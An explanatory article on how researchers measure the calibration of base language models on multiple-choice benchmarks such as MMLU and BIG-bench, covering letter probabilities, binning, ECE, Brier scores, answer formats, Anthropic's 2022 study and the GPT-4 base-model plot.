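# Calibration of base language models on multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks

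## How answer probabilities are read, plotted and scored

Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the forecasts come true. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next, and researchers can read those probabilities directly. If the passage is an exam question with lettered options, followed by "Answer:", the possible next tokens include A, B, C and D, and the probability of each letter works as a forecast that its option is correct. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct, and the same holds for other probabilities.

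A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text but has not been post-trained. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards the replies that people prefer). Because a base model has not been trained specifically to answer exam questions or to express doubt, any agreement between its letter probabilities and the facts must come from learning to predict text. Researchers therefore test base models separately from the assistants built on them.

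### MMLU and BIG-bench

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the benchmark used for most of the measurements. Students collected its questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects in four groups: the humanities, the social sciences, science and mathematics, and a group for other subjects, including medicine and business. Some subjects have separate tests at different levels, such as high school psychology and professional psychology. Every question has four options, so random guessing has an expected accuracy of 25%.

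The collection holds 15,908 questions. Hendrycks and colleagues put 14,079 of them in the test set, with at least 100 for each subject. They set aside 1,540 for choosing settings and five per subject as solved examples in prompts. Non-specialists recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5% right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, reached 43.9% with solved examples in the prompt, while the three smaller versions stayed near 25%. The spread in difficulty is useful for calibration because testing the whole probability scale requires both questions on which the model is nearly certain and questions on which it is guessing.

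BIG-bench is a more varied collection of tasks, contributed by a large group of researchers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study at the AI company Anthropic, used all of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks. Because the expected score from guessing depends on the number of options, the study rescaled accuracy when comparing tasks, with guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. By default, BIG-bench uses a full-text format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the whole answer. MMLU's own prompt uses a lettered format, which labels the options with letters and requires the model to give only the letter.

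### One question, step by step

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an MMLU question about which combination of inputs is not allowed in an SR latch built from NOR gates. An SR latch is a circuit that stores one bit and has two inputs, S and R. The four options are the four combinations of 0 and 1, and the correct one is D, where both inputs are 1.

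The researcher first writes a prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues start theirs with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about the subject follow, with answers. Next come the question and its options, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts several, often five, before the question, each with its correct letter filled in.

The model processes the prompt and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

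$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which in current models means tens of thousands of tokens or more. The researcher keeps only the entries for the four letters. With invented numbers, the latch question might come out like this:

| Letter | Option | Letter probability | Rescaled letter probability |
|---|---|---|---|
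| A | S=0, R=0 | 0.06 | 0.075 |
| B | S=0, R=1 | 0.08 | 0.100 |
| C | S=1, R=0 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| D | S=1, R=1 | 0.56 | 0.700 |
| Total | | 0.80 | 1.000 |

The total letter probability is 0.80. The other 0.20 has gone to tokens that are not answer letters, such as a line break or the first word of a sentence. Rescaling removes this remainder by dividing each letter probability by the total:

$$q_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

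The result is the same as if the vocabulary had consisted of the four letters alone.

Rescaling never changes which letter is most probable, but it does change the model's apparent confidence, which in the example rises from 56% to 70% for D. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) takes the letter probability from the token logits without rescaling, so the model appears less confident when the letters' total probability is low. Kadavath and colleagues describe a probability distribution among the available options, which suggests that they rescale, but their appendix on metrics doesn't state this step. Two studies that run the same model on the same questions can therefore report different confidence solely because one rescales and the other doesn't.

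The last step is to choose the letter with the highest probability as the answer. Zheng and colleagues follow this rule and note that the original MMLU code and the widely used public evaluation frameworks do the same. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the chosen letter is correct. It ignores the size of the probability, which calibration takes into account. An answer of D counts the same toward accuracy whether its probability is 0.70 or only 0.26, narrowly ahead of the other letters.

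In a full-text format, an option such as "George Washington" takes several tokens. Its probability is the product of the token probabilities, so long options get lower probabilities than short ones. When Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters, they scored the open models on the likelihood of each option's text, normalised for length, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. This score ranks the options well enough, but it may not be the probability that an option is correct, because a model may spread its probability over other wordings of the same answer.

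### The reliability curve

Testing whether a model is calibrated requires a large group of answers with similar probabilities, because a single answer cannot show it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-3, asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, answered 23 with a confidence of 97.5%. The right answer is 46, in 23 pairs. A calibrated model gets one in forty of its answers wrong at that confidence, so this mistake alone does not show that GPT-3 is miscalibrated.

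A reliability curve shows how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy across the whole probability scale. The researcher sorts the probabilities into bins, then plots each bin's average probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its answers that were right on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because the model was right less often than its probabilities implied, and points above it show underconfidence. For example, if the answers in a bin have an average probability of 0.80 and 65% of them are right, the model is overconfident there by 15 percentage points.

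The bins can have equal width or equal count. Ten bins of equal width run from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses equal-width bins. They are easy to read, but a strong model gives most options a probability near 0 or 1, so the middle bins hold few cases and their results are noisy. Bins of equal count avoid this problem. Kadavath and colleagues sort all the probabilities from lowest to highest and divide them into ten groups of the same size. The full MMLU test set, with four options per question, gives 56,316 probabilities, or about 5,632 per group.

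Bins with equal counts also have a drawback. Three quarters of the entries on that list belong to wrong options, and a model that is accurate on the subject gives most of those a probability near zero. Seven of the ten points may then fall in the bottom left corner of the plot, leaving only two or three for the whole region above one half. The two kinds of bin can therefore produce quite different curves from the same probabilities.

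Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence in each of the 57 subjects with its accuracy in that subject. In the zero-shot setting, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points. This check is coarser than a reliability curve because overconfidence on some questions in a subject can cancel out underconfidence on others.

### Single-number scores

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the curve into one number, the average distance between the points and the diagonal:

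$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of cases in bin $m$, and $N$ the total number of cases. The term $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in the bin, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average probability. The formula weights each gap between the two by the size of its bin. When all bins hold the same number of cases, the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, which is how Kadavath and colleagues write it. An ECE of 0.05 means that stated probability and observed frequency differ by five percentage points on average. Because the formula takes absolute values, overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size produce the same ECE, and the direction of the error is visible only in the curve.

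Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end. For bins of equal count,

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. Suppose two models each have two bins of equal size. One model's bins are both off by 0.10, and the other's are off by 0.02 and 0.18. Both models have an ECE of 0.10, but the RMS error is 0.10 for the first and 0.128 for the second. Kadavath and colleagues consider RMS error better founded in theory than ECE but less common in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to measure GPT-3's calibration and found a zero-shot error of 19.4% on elementary mathematics.

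Both errors depend on the number of bins. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image classifiers, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues describe two distortions. Wide bins understate the error because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins inflate it because the share of right answers among a handful of cases deviates from its true value by chance, and once the absolute value is taken, every such deviation adds to the error. When they divided the same 40,000 images into 5,000 bins of eight instead of 15 bins, the relation between their models' ECE and accuracy reversed. Language model studies mostly use ten bins, far from that extreme, but ECEs computed with different bins still cannot be fairly ranked together.

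The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A probability of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the answer was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also tends to improve when a model answers more questions correctly, so a low score does not by itself establish good calibration.

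### Counting the top choice or all the options

The formulas do not define a "case". In the top-choice count, each question supplies one case, the probability of the letter that the model chose. In the all-options count, a four-option question supplies four, each consisting of one letter's probability and whether that option was correct. Authors call the results of both counts a reliability curve and an ECE, but the numbers from one count are not comparable with those from the other.

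In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, a model gives its top letter a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each on every question. The top letter is correct on 60 questions, and one of the other three is correct on the remaining 40.

| Group | Cases | Stated probability | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top letters | 100 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
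| Other letters | 300 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.133 | 0.033 |

The top-choice count sees only the first row, and its ECE is 0.10. The all-options count weights the rows by size and arrives at

$$0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.033 = 0.05$$

which is half as large, for the same model and the same answers.

The factor of one half applies only to four-option questions. If a model's probability for its top letter is off by $g$ and it spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the other $k-1$ letters, the gap on each of those is $g/(k-1)$, and the all-options ECE is $2g/k$. That equals the top-choice error with two options, half of it with four and two fifths of it with five. There is no single conversion factor for a suite such as BIG-bench, where the number of options varies.

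The all-options ECE can also be larger than the top-choice ECE. Suppose a model gives its top letter 0.7 and is right on 70 questions out of 100. It puts the remaining 0.3 on a single other letter each time, but the correct answers it misses are spread evenly over the other three letters. Its top-choice ECE is zero, because the top letter's probability matches its accuracy and the measure ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. Its all-options ECE is 0.10, because the letters given 0.3 and the letters given 0 are each correct 10% of the time.

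Plotting all the options also changes the shape of the curve. When rescaled letter probabilities add up to 1 and each question has exactly one correct option, the average probability over all the options is 0.25, and so is the share of options that are correct. Overconfidence at some probabilities must therefore be balanced by underconfidence at others. In the table, the top letters are correct less often than their probabilities imply, and the other letters more often. An overconfident model's all-options curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal, lying above it on the left and below it on the right, whereas a top-choice curve can lie below the diagonal along its whole length. If the letter probabilities are not rescaled, this balance disappears, and probability lost to other tokens shifts the whole all-options curve towards underconfidence.

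Minderer and colleagues give the formal definitions that stand behind this. Full calibration requires that, among all the questions on which the model states a particular set of probabilities $p$, each option $y$ is correct with frequency $p_y$:

$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = p) = p_y$$

Almost no two questions receive exactly the same four probabilities, so a benchmark can't test this condition directly. Top-label calibration requires only that the most probable answer be right as often as its probability implies. The all-options count tests another weaker condition by pooling every option that received a given probability, whether or not it was the model's first choice. A fully calibrated model passes both tests, but passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

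The main studies of base models differ on whether to count all the answer options or only the top choice. The plot of GPT-4's base model on MMLU counts all the options, while He et al. use only the top choice, in ten bins. Kadavath et al. draw their curves from all the options but compute their ECE from the top choice only, following what they take to be the convention. They note that this makes the ECE larger, so estimating it by eye from one of their curves will give a smaller number than the one they report.

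Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an all-options count, which treats the probabilities of all four letters as separate cases, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with that. The chat version of Gemma 3 (4B), a small Google model, answers 58.14% of the questions correctly and has a Brier score of 0.4161. Averaged over four options, a question's score is at most 0.25 if the model answers correctly and 0.50 if it doesn't, so at that accuracy the overall score cannot exceed about 0.35. A top-choice count would fit much better, because a model that put 100% on every answer it chose would score 0.4186. Gemma's figure is for a post-trained model, but the base models' results are in the same table and use the same method. Their errors are probably safer to compare with other top-choice results than with all-options ones.

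### Calibration, knowledge and ranking

A model can be perfectly calibrated while performing no better than chance. If it assigns 0.25 to every option of every four-option question and is right a quarter of the time, all its predictions fall in a single bin where the stated probability and the observed frequency are both 0.25. This holds whether the count includes only the top choice or all the options, so the ECE and the RMS error are zero either way, and the reliability curve is one point on the diagonal. A low ECE from a weak model on a hard subject may reflect only near-uniform probabilities like these. The ECE should therefore always appear with the accuracy, and the curve is more informative if it extends to high probabilities.

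The Brier score does separate the two things. In the all-options count the uniform guesser scores 0.1875. The overconfident model of the 100 questions, with 0.7 on its top letter and 60 right answers, scores 0.15, which is better despite its calibration error. That score breaks down into three parts:

$$0.15 = 0.1875 - 0.0408 + 0.0033$$

The first term is the score for uniform guessing. The second is the credit for telling likely options from unlikely ones, which depends on how far the observed frequencies, 0.60 and 0.133, are from 0.25. The third is the penalty for miscalibration, the weighted average of the squared gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model stated 0.60 and 0.133 instead of 0.70 and 0.10, the penalty would be zero, but the score would fall only to about 0.147. Most of the possible improvement for this model would therefore come from knowing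 more answers.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities makes it underconfident but doesn't change its AUROC. A model that gives 0.99 to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 0.95 to answers that are right 40% of the time, is badly overconfident, but its probabilities are still useful for deciding which answers to check first.

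The AUROC also depends on whether only the chosen answers or all the options are counted. With only the chosen answers, it measures how well the model's probabilities separate its right answers from its mistakes. In the example of the 100 questions, this AUROC is 0.5, because all the chosen answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, have the same probability of 0.7. With all the options, the AUROC measures how well the probabilities pick out correct options, and it is 0.73 because the correct option usually has a higher probability than an incorrect one.

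Calibration and ranking also respond differently to changes in the prompt. In a related test by Kadavath and colleagues, a model judged whether an answer it had proposed was true. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the calibration of these judgements more than their AUROC. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the logits by one fixed number, which makes every forecast more cautious or every forecast more confident. Minderer and colleagues point out that this doesn't change accuracy, because the same letter still has the highest probability.

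## Lettered options, BIG-bench and Anthropic's 2022 study

How well calibrated a base model appears depends heavily on the form of the question. Until 2022, most researchers who gave language models multiple-choice tests used a full-text format, in which the prompt contained only the question and the researcher compared the probabilities of the candidate answers as continuations. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, found this method in nearly every large-model project they knew of. Kadavath and colleagues used a lettered format instead, and their largest models produced calibration curves close to the diagonal.

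### Why the full text of an option makes a poor forecast

A language model spreads its probability over every possible string of text, and the listed options are only a few of those strings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle", and only the whirlpool bath makes sense. A model that isn't given the list puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", a much more common term for the same idea, which leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Similarly, a model asked for the first American president might put 0.5 on "Washington" and 0.3 on "George Washington". Its total for the right man is 0.8, but if the listed option is "George Washington", the researcher records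 0.3.

The competition can be strong enough to reverse an answer. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" came out ahead when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.". In another example, about why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave the answer that it was 3 AM a log-probability of about −16 and a slightly reworded version with the time as 3:30 about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first answer has a probability of roughly one in nine million and the second is about 55 times less likely. The two answers are equally good, and neither probability can be read as the chance that the answer is correct.

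*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formal measure of the effect. For each listed option $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including $\ell$ itself. With $x$ as the prompt, the amount of competition is

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell}\bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr)$$

which is the probability that belongs to the listed answers in meaning but has gone to other wordings. The same paper shows when competition cannot change the model's choice. The choice is safe if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options.

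Unlisted strings can distort calibration even when they don't affect accuracy. Suppose that three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and that the other 0.3 lies on unlisted strings. The first option leads by 0.4, so the unlisted 0.3 cannot change the model's choice. If the unlisted strings are all rewordings of the first option, the model's probability for that answer is 0.8. If they are all rewordings of the second, it is 0.5. Rescaling over the three listed options gives 0.71 in both cases, which is 9 points too low in the first case and 21 points too high in the second.

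Full-text scores also penalise long options, and researchers correct for this in several ways. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, list four scores for an option $a$ after a question $q$:

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ |
| By token | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ divided by the number of tokens in $a$ |
| By character | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ divided by the number of characters in $a$ |
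| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\ln \dfrac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$ |

The PMI score measures how much more likely an option becomes once the question is in the prompt, so it doesn't penalize options for being long or using rare wording. Holtzman and colleagues propose a version that replaces "Answer:" with a short phrase suited to the task.

All four scores can rank options, but the corrected ones are no longer probabilities, and the choice of correction changes the apparent confidence even when the model and question stay the same. For example, one option might be a single token with a probability of 0.10, and another might have four tokens with a probability of 0.60 each. The product for the longer option is 0.13, so rescaling the uncorrected probabilities to sum to 1 gives it 56%. Correcting by token takes the fourth root of that product, which is 0.60, and rescaling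 then gives the longer option 86%.

Researchers have chosen among these corrections by accuracy, and the best choice depends on the benchmark. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Holtzman and colleagues measured the largest GPT-3 at 33.2% with no correction, 43.8% with the correction by token and 58.0% with their PMI score. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the best continuation of a passage, the correction by token did best with 77.2%, while PMI scored 53.5%. Gu and colleagues compared the four scores on 15 open base models. On MMLU, the correction by character was the most accurate for seven of the models and PMI for the other eight. They chose the correction by character, which averaged 0.4 percentage points below the best choice for each model. The character and PMI corrections are about equally accurate on MMLU, but they can assign quite different confidence to the same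 answer.

### Tying letters to options

A lettered format avoids most of these difficulties. Each option corresponds to a single token, so its length no longer matters, and a letter has no synonyms that could take probability away from it. Two tokens for the same letter can still compete, however. Gu and colleagues point out that most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Their standard prompt puts a space before each option's letter so that it is the same token in the list and in the answer.

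The lettered format also requires a skill unrelated to the question's subject. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives an example in which the model is told that corn is yellow and then asked what colour it is. The model has to find the answer, "yellow", and then convert it into the letter beside it in the list. Robinson and colleagues named this second step symbol binding. A model that can't do it may find the right answer and still put its probability on the wrong letter.

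They demonstrated the failure with GPT-3. When a question listed pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order, GPT-3's most probable letter was A, for pizza. When they put French beans first and pizza last, it was still A. To compare models, they presented each four-option question in all 24 possible orders and recorded which option the model chose each time. The score for a question is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent option. A model that chooses the same option in every order scores 100%, even if that option is always wrong. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option stands first in six of the 24 orders.

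Robinson and colleagues ran this test on 100 questions from OpenBookQA. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored close to 25%, the lowest score possible. A model choosing at random in each order would average about 35%, so GPT-2 was probably choosing by letter, regardless of the answer beside it. Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on computer code, and the largest InstructGPT, a post-trained GPT-3, chose the same answer in most orders. GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two. Solved examples in the prompt raised most models' scores, especially GPT-3's.

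On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 answered 41.4% of the questions correctly with letters and 57.4% with the best full-text scoring method, while Codex answered 83.0% correctly with letters and 65.6% with full text. Testing only GPT-3 would have suggested that the lettered format was worse.

Weak symbol binding also distorts calibration, making a model look underconfident or overconfident depending on which letters receive the misplaced probability. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its preferred option and is right 90% of the time, but ties letters to options only partially, so that 30% of its probability is spread evenly over the four letters. The letter of its preferred option then gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.70, and the model appears underconfident by about 20 points. If the 30% always went to the same letter instead, the model would sometimes choose that letter for reasons unrelated to the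 question, and would be overconfident in those answers.

Base models acquire the skill with size and training. Gu and colleagues collected published scores that show this change within one family of open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. All the scores in this table come from prompts with 25 solved examples. The full-text scores are from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the lettered ones are from Meta's documentation for Llama 3.

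| Base model | Full-text accuracy | Lettered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2% | 78.6% |

The smallest model scores nearly the same in both formats, while Llama 3 8B scores 18 points higher with letters. The two stronger models are almost equal with full text but 11 points apart with letters. Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller base models need the full-text format and that larger ones can use the letters. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a single base model of 1.6 billion parameters, tested on an Arabic counterpart of MMLU in both formats at several points in its training. The full-text format measured the model's progress more reliably.

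These comparisons measure accuracy, but they also matter for testing calibration. If a small base model is badly calibrated in a lettered format, the cause may be weak symbol binding rather than poor estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct.

### Calibration results before the Anthropic study

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* whether the probabilities of the strongest public models matched their accuracy, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". They mainly tested T5, which Google had pretrained to fill in missing pieces of text. They also tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets, and two smaller models, BART and GPT-2 large. Their prompts listed the options with letters, but they scored the full text of each option and then rescaled the scores across the options. They computed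 ECE with the all-options count. The questions came from several held-out question-answering datasets and from MMLU.

| Model | Parameters | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | MMLU | 26.8% | 0.248 |
| T5 | 11 billion | MMLU | 27.4% | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | MMLU | 43.7% | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | MMLU | 47.9% | 0.175 |
| BART | 0.4 billion | Other datasets | 29.5% | 0.225 |
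| GPT-2 large | 0.7 billion | Other datasets | 27.2% | 0.244 |

With four options, the ECE computed over all options can be half the ECE computed over top choices alone. If that ratio holds here, the smaller T5 was overconfident by about 50 percentage points on MMLU, assigning its chosen answers a probability of around 77% while getting 27% of them right. Jiang and colleagues also observed that most of the models' probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

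Wording contributed to the error even though the prompt displayed the options. In a question about a character who had practised for months for a driving exam, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, but the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. The probabilities for four paraphrases add up to more than 1, so they don't come from a single distribution. They show how sensitive the score is to word choice, but not how probability was divided among the words.

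Jiang and colleagues then tried to remove this sensitivity. They translated each option into German and back to obtain several paraphrases, and added up the paraphrases' probabilities. This reduced the ECE on MMLU from 0.144 to 0.122 in a version of UnifiedQA that they had already trained further for better calibration. Temperature scaling alone reduced it to 0.075. Wording therefore seems to have been a smaller problem in that model than general overconfidence, although a handful of machine-made paraphrases cannot cover every way of expressing an answer.

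Their results are weak evidence about the calibration of large base models given a few solved examples. T5, BART and GPT-2 large scored close to chance before further training, and all three were tested without solved examples in the prompt. UnifiedQA had more knowledge, but it was no longer a base model.

DeepMind reported the first encouraging result in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), by Rae and colleagues. The paper introduced Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, and briefly tested its calibration on MMLU. It describes Gopher as well calibrated on the benchmark, citing a plot in an appendix. With five examples in the prompt, Gopher's accuracy ranged from 23.7% on high school mathematics to 84.2% on world religions, so the benchmark included both questions it could answer and questions on which it was guessing.

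Gopher's training data could have made its calibration on MMLU look better than it was. Rae and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled some of their test sets, but they had assembled the training text before MMLU appeared and did not filter it for MMLU's questions. A model that has memorised a question and its answer is confident and right, which adds a point near the top right corner of the reliability curve. The number of MMLU questions in Gopher's training text, if any, is unknown.

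The BIG-bench collaboration published a calibration analysis of a wide range of models in 2022. According to Kadavath and colleagues, that analysis included only the model's top prediction on each question and found that calibration improved with model size. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of the two sizes of T5 and UnifiedQA also showed calibration improving with size. Kadavath and colleagues say the Gopher result led them to try a variety of multiple-choice formats.

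### Anthropic's models, questions and prompt

Kadavath and colleagues studied four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained each on 850 billion tokens of text, about 10% of it computer code. The researchers left out smaller models because they performed poorly on many of the tests. The code may have affected how well the models handled lettered options, since Robinson and colleagues found much better symbol binding in Codex than in GPT-3 and suggested that models learn from code to associate names with values. But a GPT-2 trained on code did no better than the original in their tests, so code alone was not enough.

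The multiple-choice questions came from five sources. Besides all of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks and MMLU, the study used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, QuALITY, which tests the comprehension of long passages, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues took their prompt format from earlier work, including the Gopher paper. Their example asks who was the first president of the United States and offers Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. The lettered prompt and BIG-bench's default prompt for this question differ in only a few places:

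| Part of the prompt | Lettered format | BIG-bench default |
|---|---|---|
| First line | "Question:" and the question | "Question:" and the question |
| Line before the options | "Choices:" | None |
| Second option | "(B) George Washington" | "choice: George Washington" |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |
| Expected answer | "(B)" | "George Washington" |

For few-shot prompts, Kadavath and colleagues chose the solved examples at random from the test questions. On BIG-bench, the examples came from the same task as the question. On MMLU, they came from anywhere in the benchmark, so a question about law might follow solved questions about chemistry and nutrition. MMLU's standard prompt instead takes its five examples from the subject being tested.

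Drawing examples from the test set gives the model the correct answers to a few other test questions. This is unlikely to matter much on MMLU, where two random questions seldom have anything in common. But some BIG-bench tasks consist of many variations on one pattern, so a few solved examples may show the model how to answer the rest. The study's five-shot results are therefore not strictly comparable with results from MMLU's own five-shot prompt.

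### Size, examples and format

On the pooled BIG-bench tasks, calibration improved with model size. The ECE fell, the RMS calibration error showed much the same trend, and the largest models' curves followed the diagonal closely. Kadavath and colleagues report that larger models were better calibrated in almost all the cases they examined, including MMLU and the three other benchmarks. Accuracy also rose with size, but models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

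The 800-million-parameter model had a larger calibration error than the 52-billion-parameter model. It would have been calibrated if it had given every option equal probability, so its probabilities must have varied in ways that the answers did not justify.

Part of the BIG-bench curve can be well calibrated without any knowledge of the answers. The tasks have different numbers of options, so a model could assign equal probability to every option, giving each 0.5 in a two-option task, 0.25 in a four-option task and 0.1 in a ten-option task. These probabilities would match the observed frequencies and place several points on the lower half of the diagonal. Only the region above 0.5 requires knowledge of the answers. MMLU is a stricter test in this respect because all its questions have the same number of options.

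Pooling also lets opposite errors on different tasks cancel out, and the study's appendix shows fairly poor calibration on a group of large tasks. A pooled curve near the diagonal means the probabilities are reliable on average over this mixture of tasks, but a user who asks only one kind of question may see larger errors.

The number of examples affected calibration less than its effect on accuracy in other work would suggest. Kadavath and colleagues typically found good calibration with zero-shot prompts, which had no instructions or other text around the question. Adding five solved examples improved calibration further on BIG-bench. It is hard to tell from this comparison whether the gain came from familiarity with the task or with the answer format, since the examples showed both.

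On the same BIG-bench questions, calibration was poorer with BIG-bench's default format than with letters. Both prompts display the options, so their visibility cannot explain the difference. With the default format, the model has to write out the answer instead of giving a letter. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the lettered format makes calibration easier because each option corresponds to one token.

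The Anthropic researchers also consider it crucial that the model sees the options before choosing. Otherwise, they would not expect calibrated probabilities, because "Washington" and a longer description of the same man would both be valid answers. The experiments by Holtzman and colleagues support this reasoning, but they measured accuracy rather than calibration. The BIG-bench format comparison doesn't test it either, since both formats show the options. There is therefore more direct evidence for using letters instead of written-out answers than for showing the options.

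The good results also depended on every option being a concrete answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration worsened. However, the largest model did well when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false.

Most of the findings appear only as plots, without tables of ECE values for the four models. Readers can see how the models rank and the general shape of the curves, but they cannot tell precisely how much better calibrated the 52-billion-parameter model was than the 12-billion one, or whether a small difference from another study is real. Anthropic has not released the models, so outside researchers cannot recompute the values or try other prompts. The results also cover only one family of models from 2022, and later tests of open base models have found good calibration with some families and prompts and clear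 errors with others.

The choice of format is another reason for caution. Kadavath and colleagues chose the lettered prompt after trying several formats, and they stress that their models are calibrated when the questions have the right one. This kind of selection tends to show the models at their best. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the same format worked on five quite different collections of questions and Rae and colleagues had already reported good calibration for Gopher. But the curves show what these base models could achieve with a favourable prompt, so a researcher who uses a different one should measure calibration again.

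## The GPT-4 base-model plot on MMLU

Anthropic did not publish a table of calibration errors with its curves. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) reports a very small ECE, 0.007, for a much stronger base model on part of MMLU. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on public and licensed text and then post-trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. One figure in the report compares the model's calibration before and after post-training.

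The figure shows two reliability curves, with the base model in the left panel and the post-trained model in the right. For each model, OpenAI sorted the probabilities of A, B, C and D on every question into bins and plotted the share of options in each bin that were correct. The post-trained model's ECE on the same questions is 0.074, about ten times the base model's. OpenAI calls the base model "highly calibrated" and says that post-training hurts calibration significantly. The probabilities in both panels come from the models' token scores. Asking the models to state their confidence in words would be a different test, which OpenAI did not run here.

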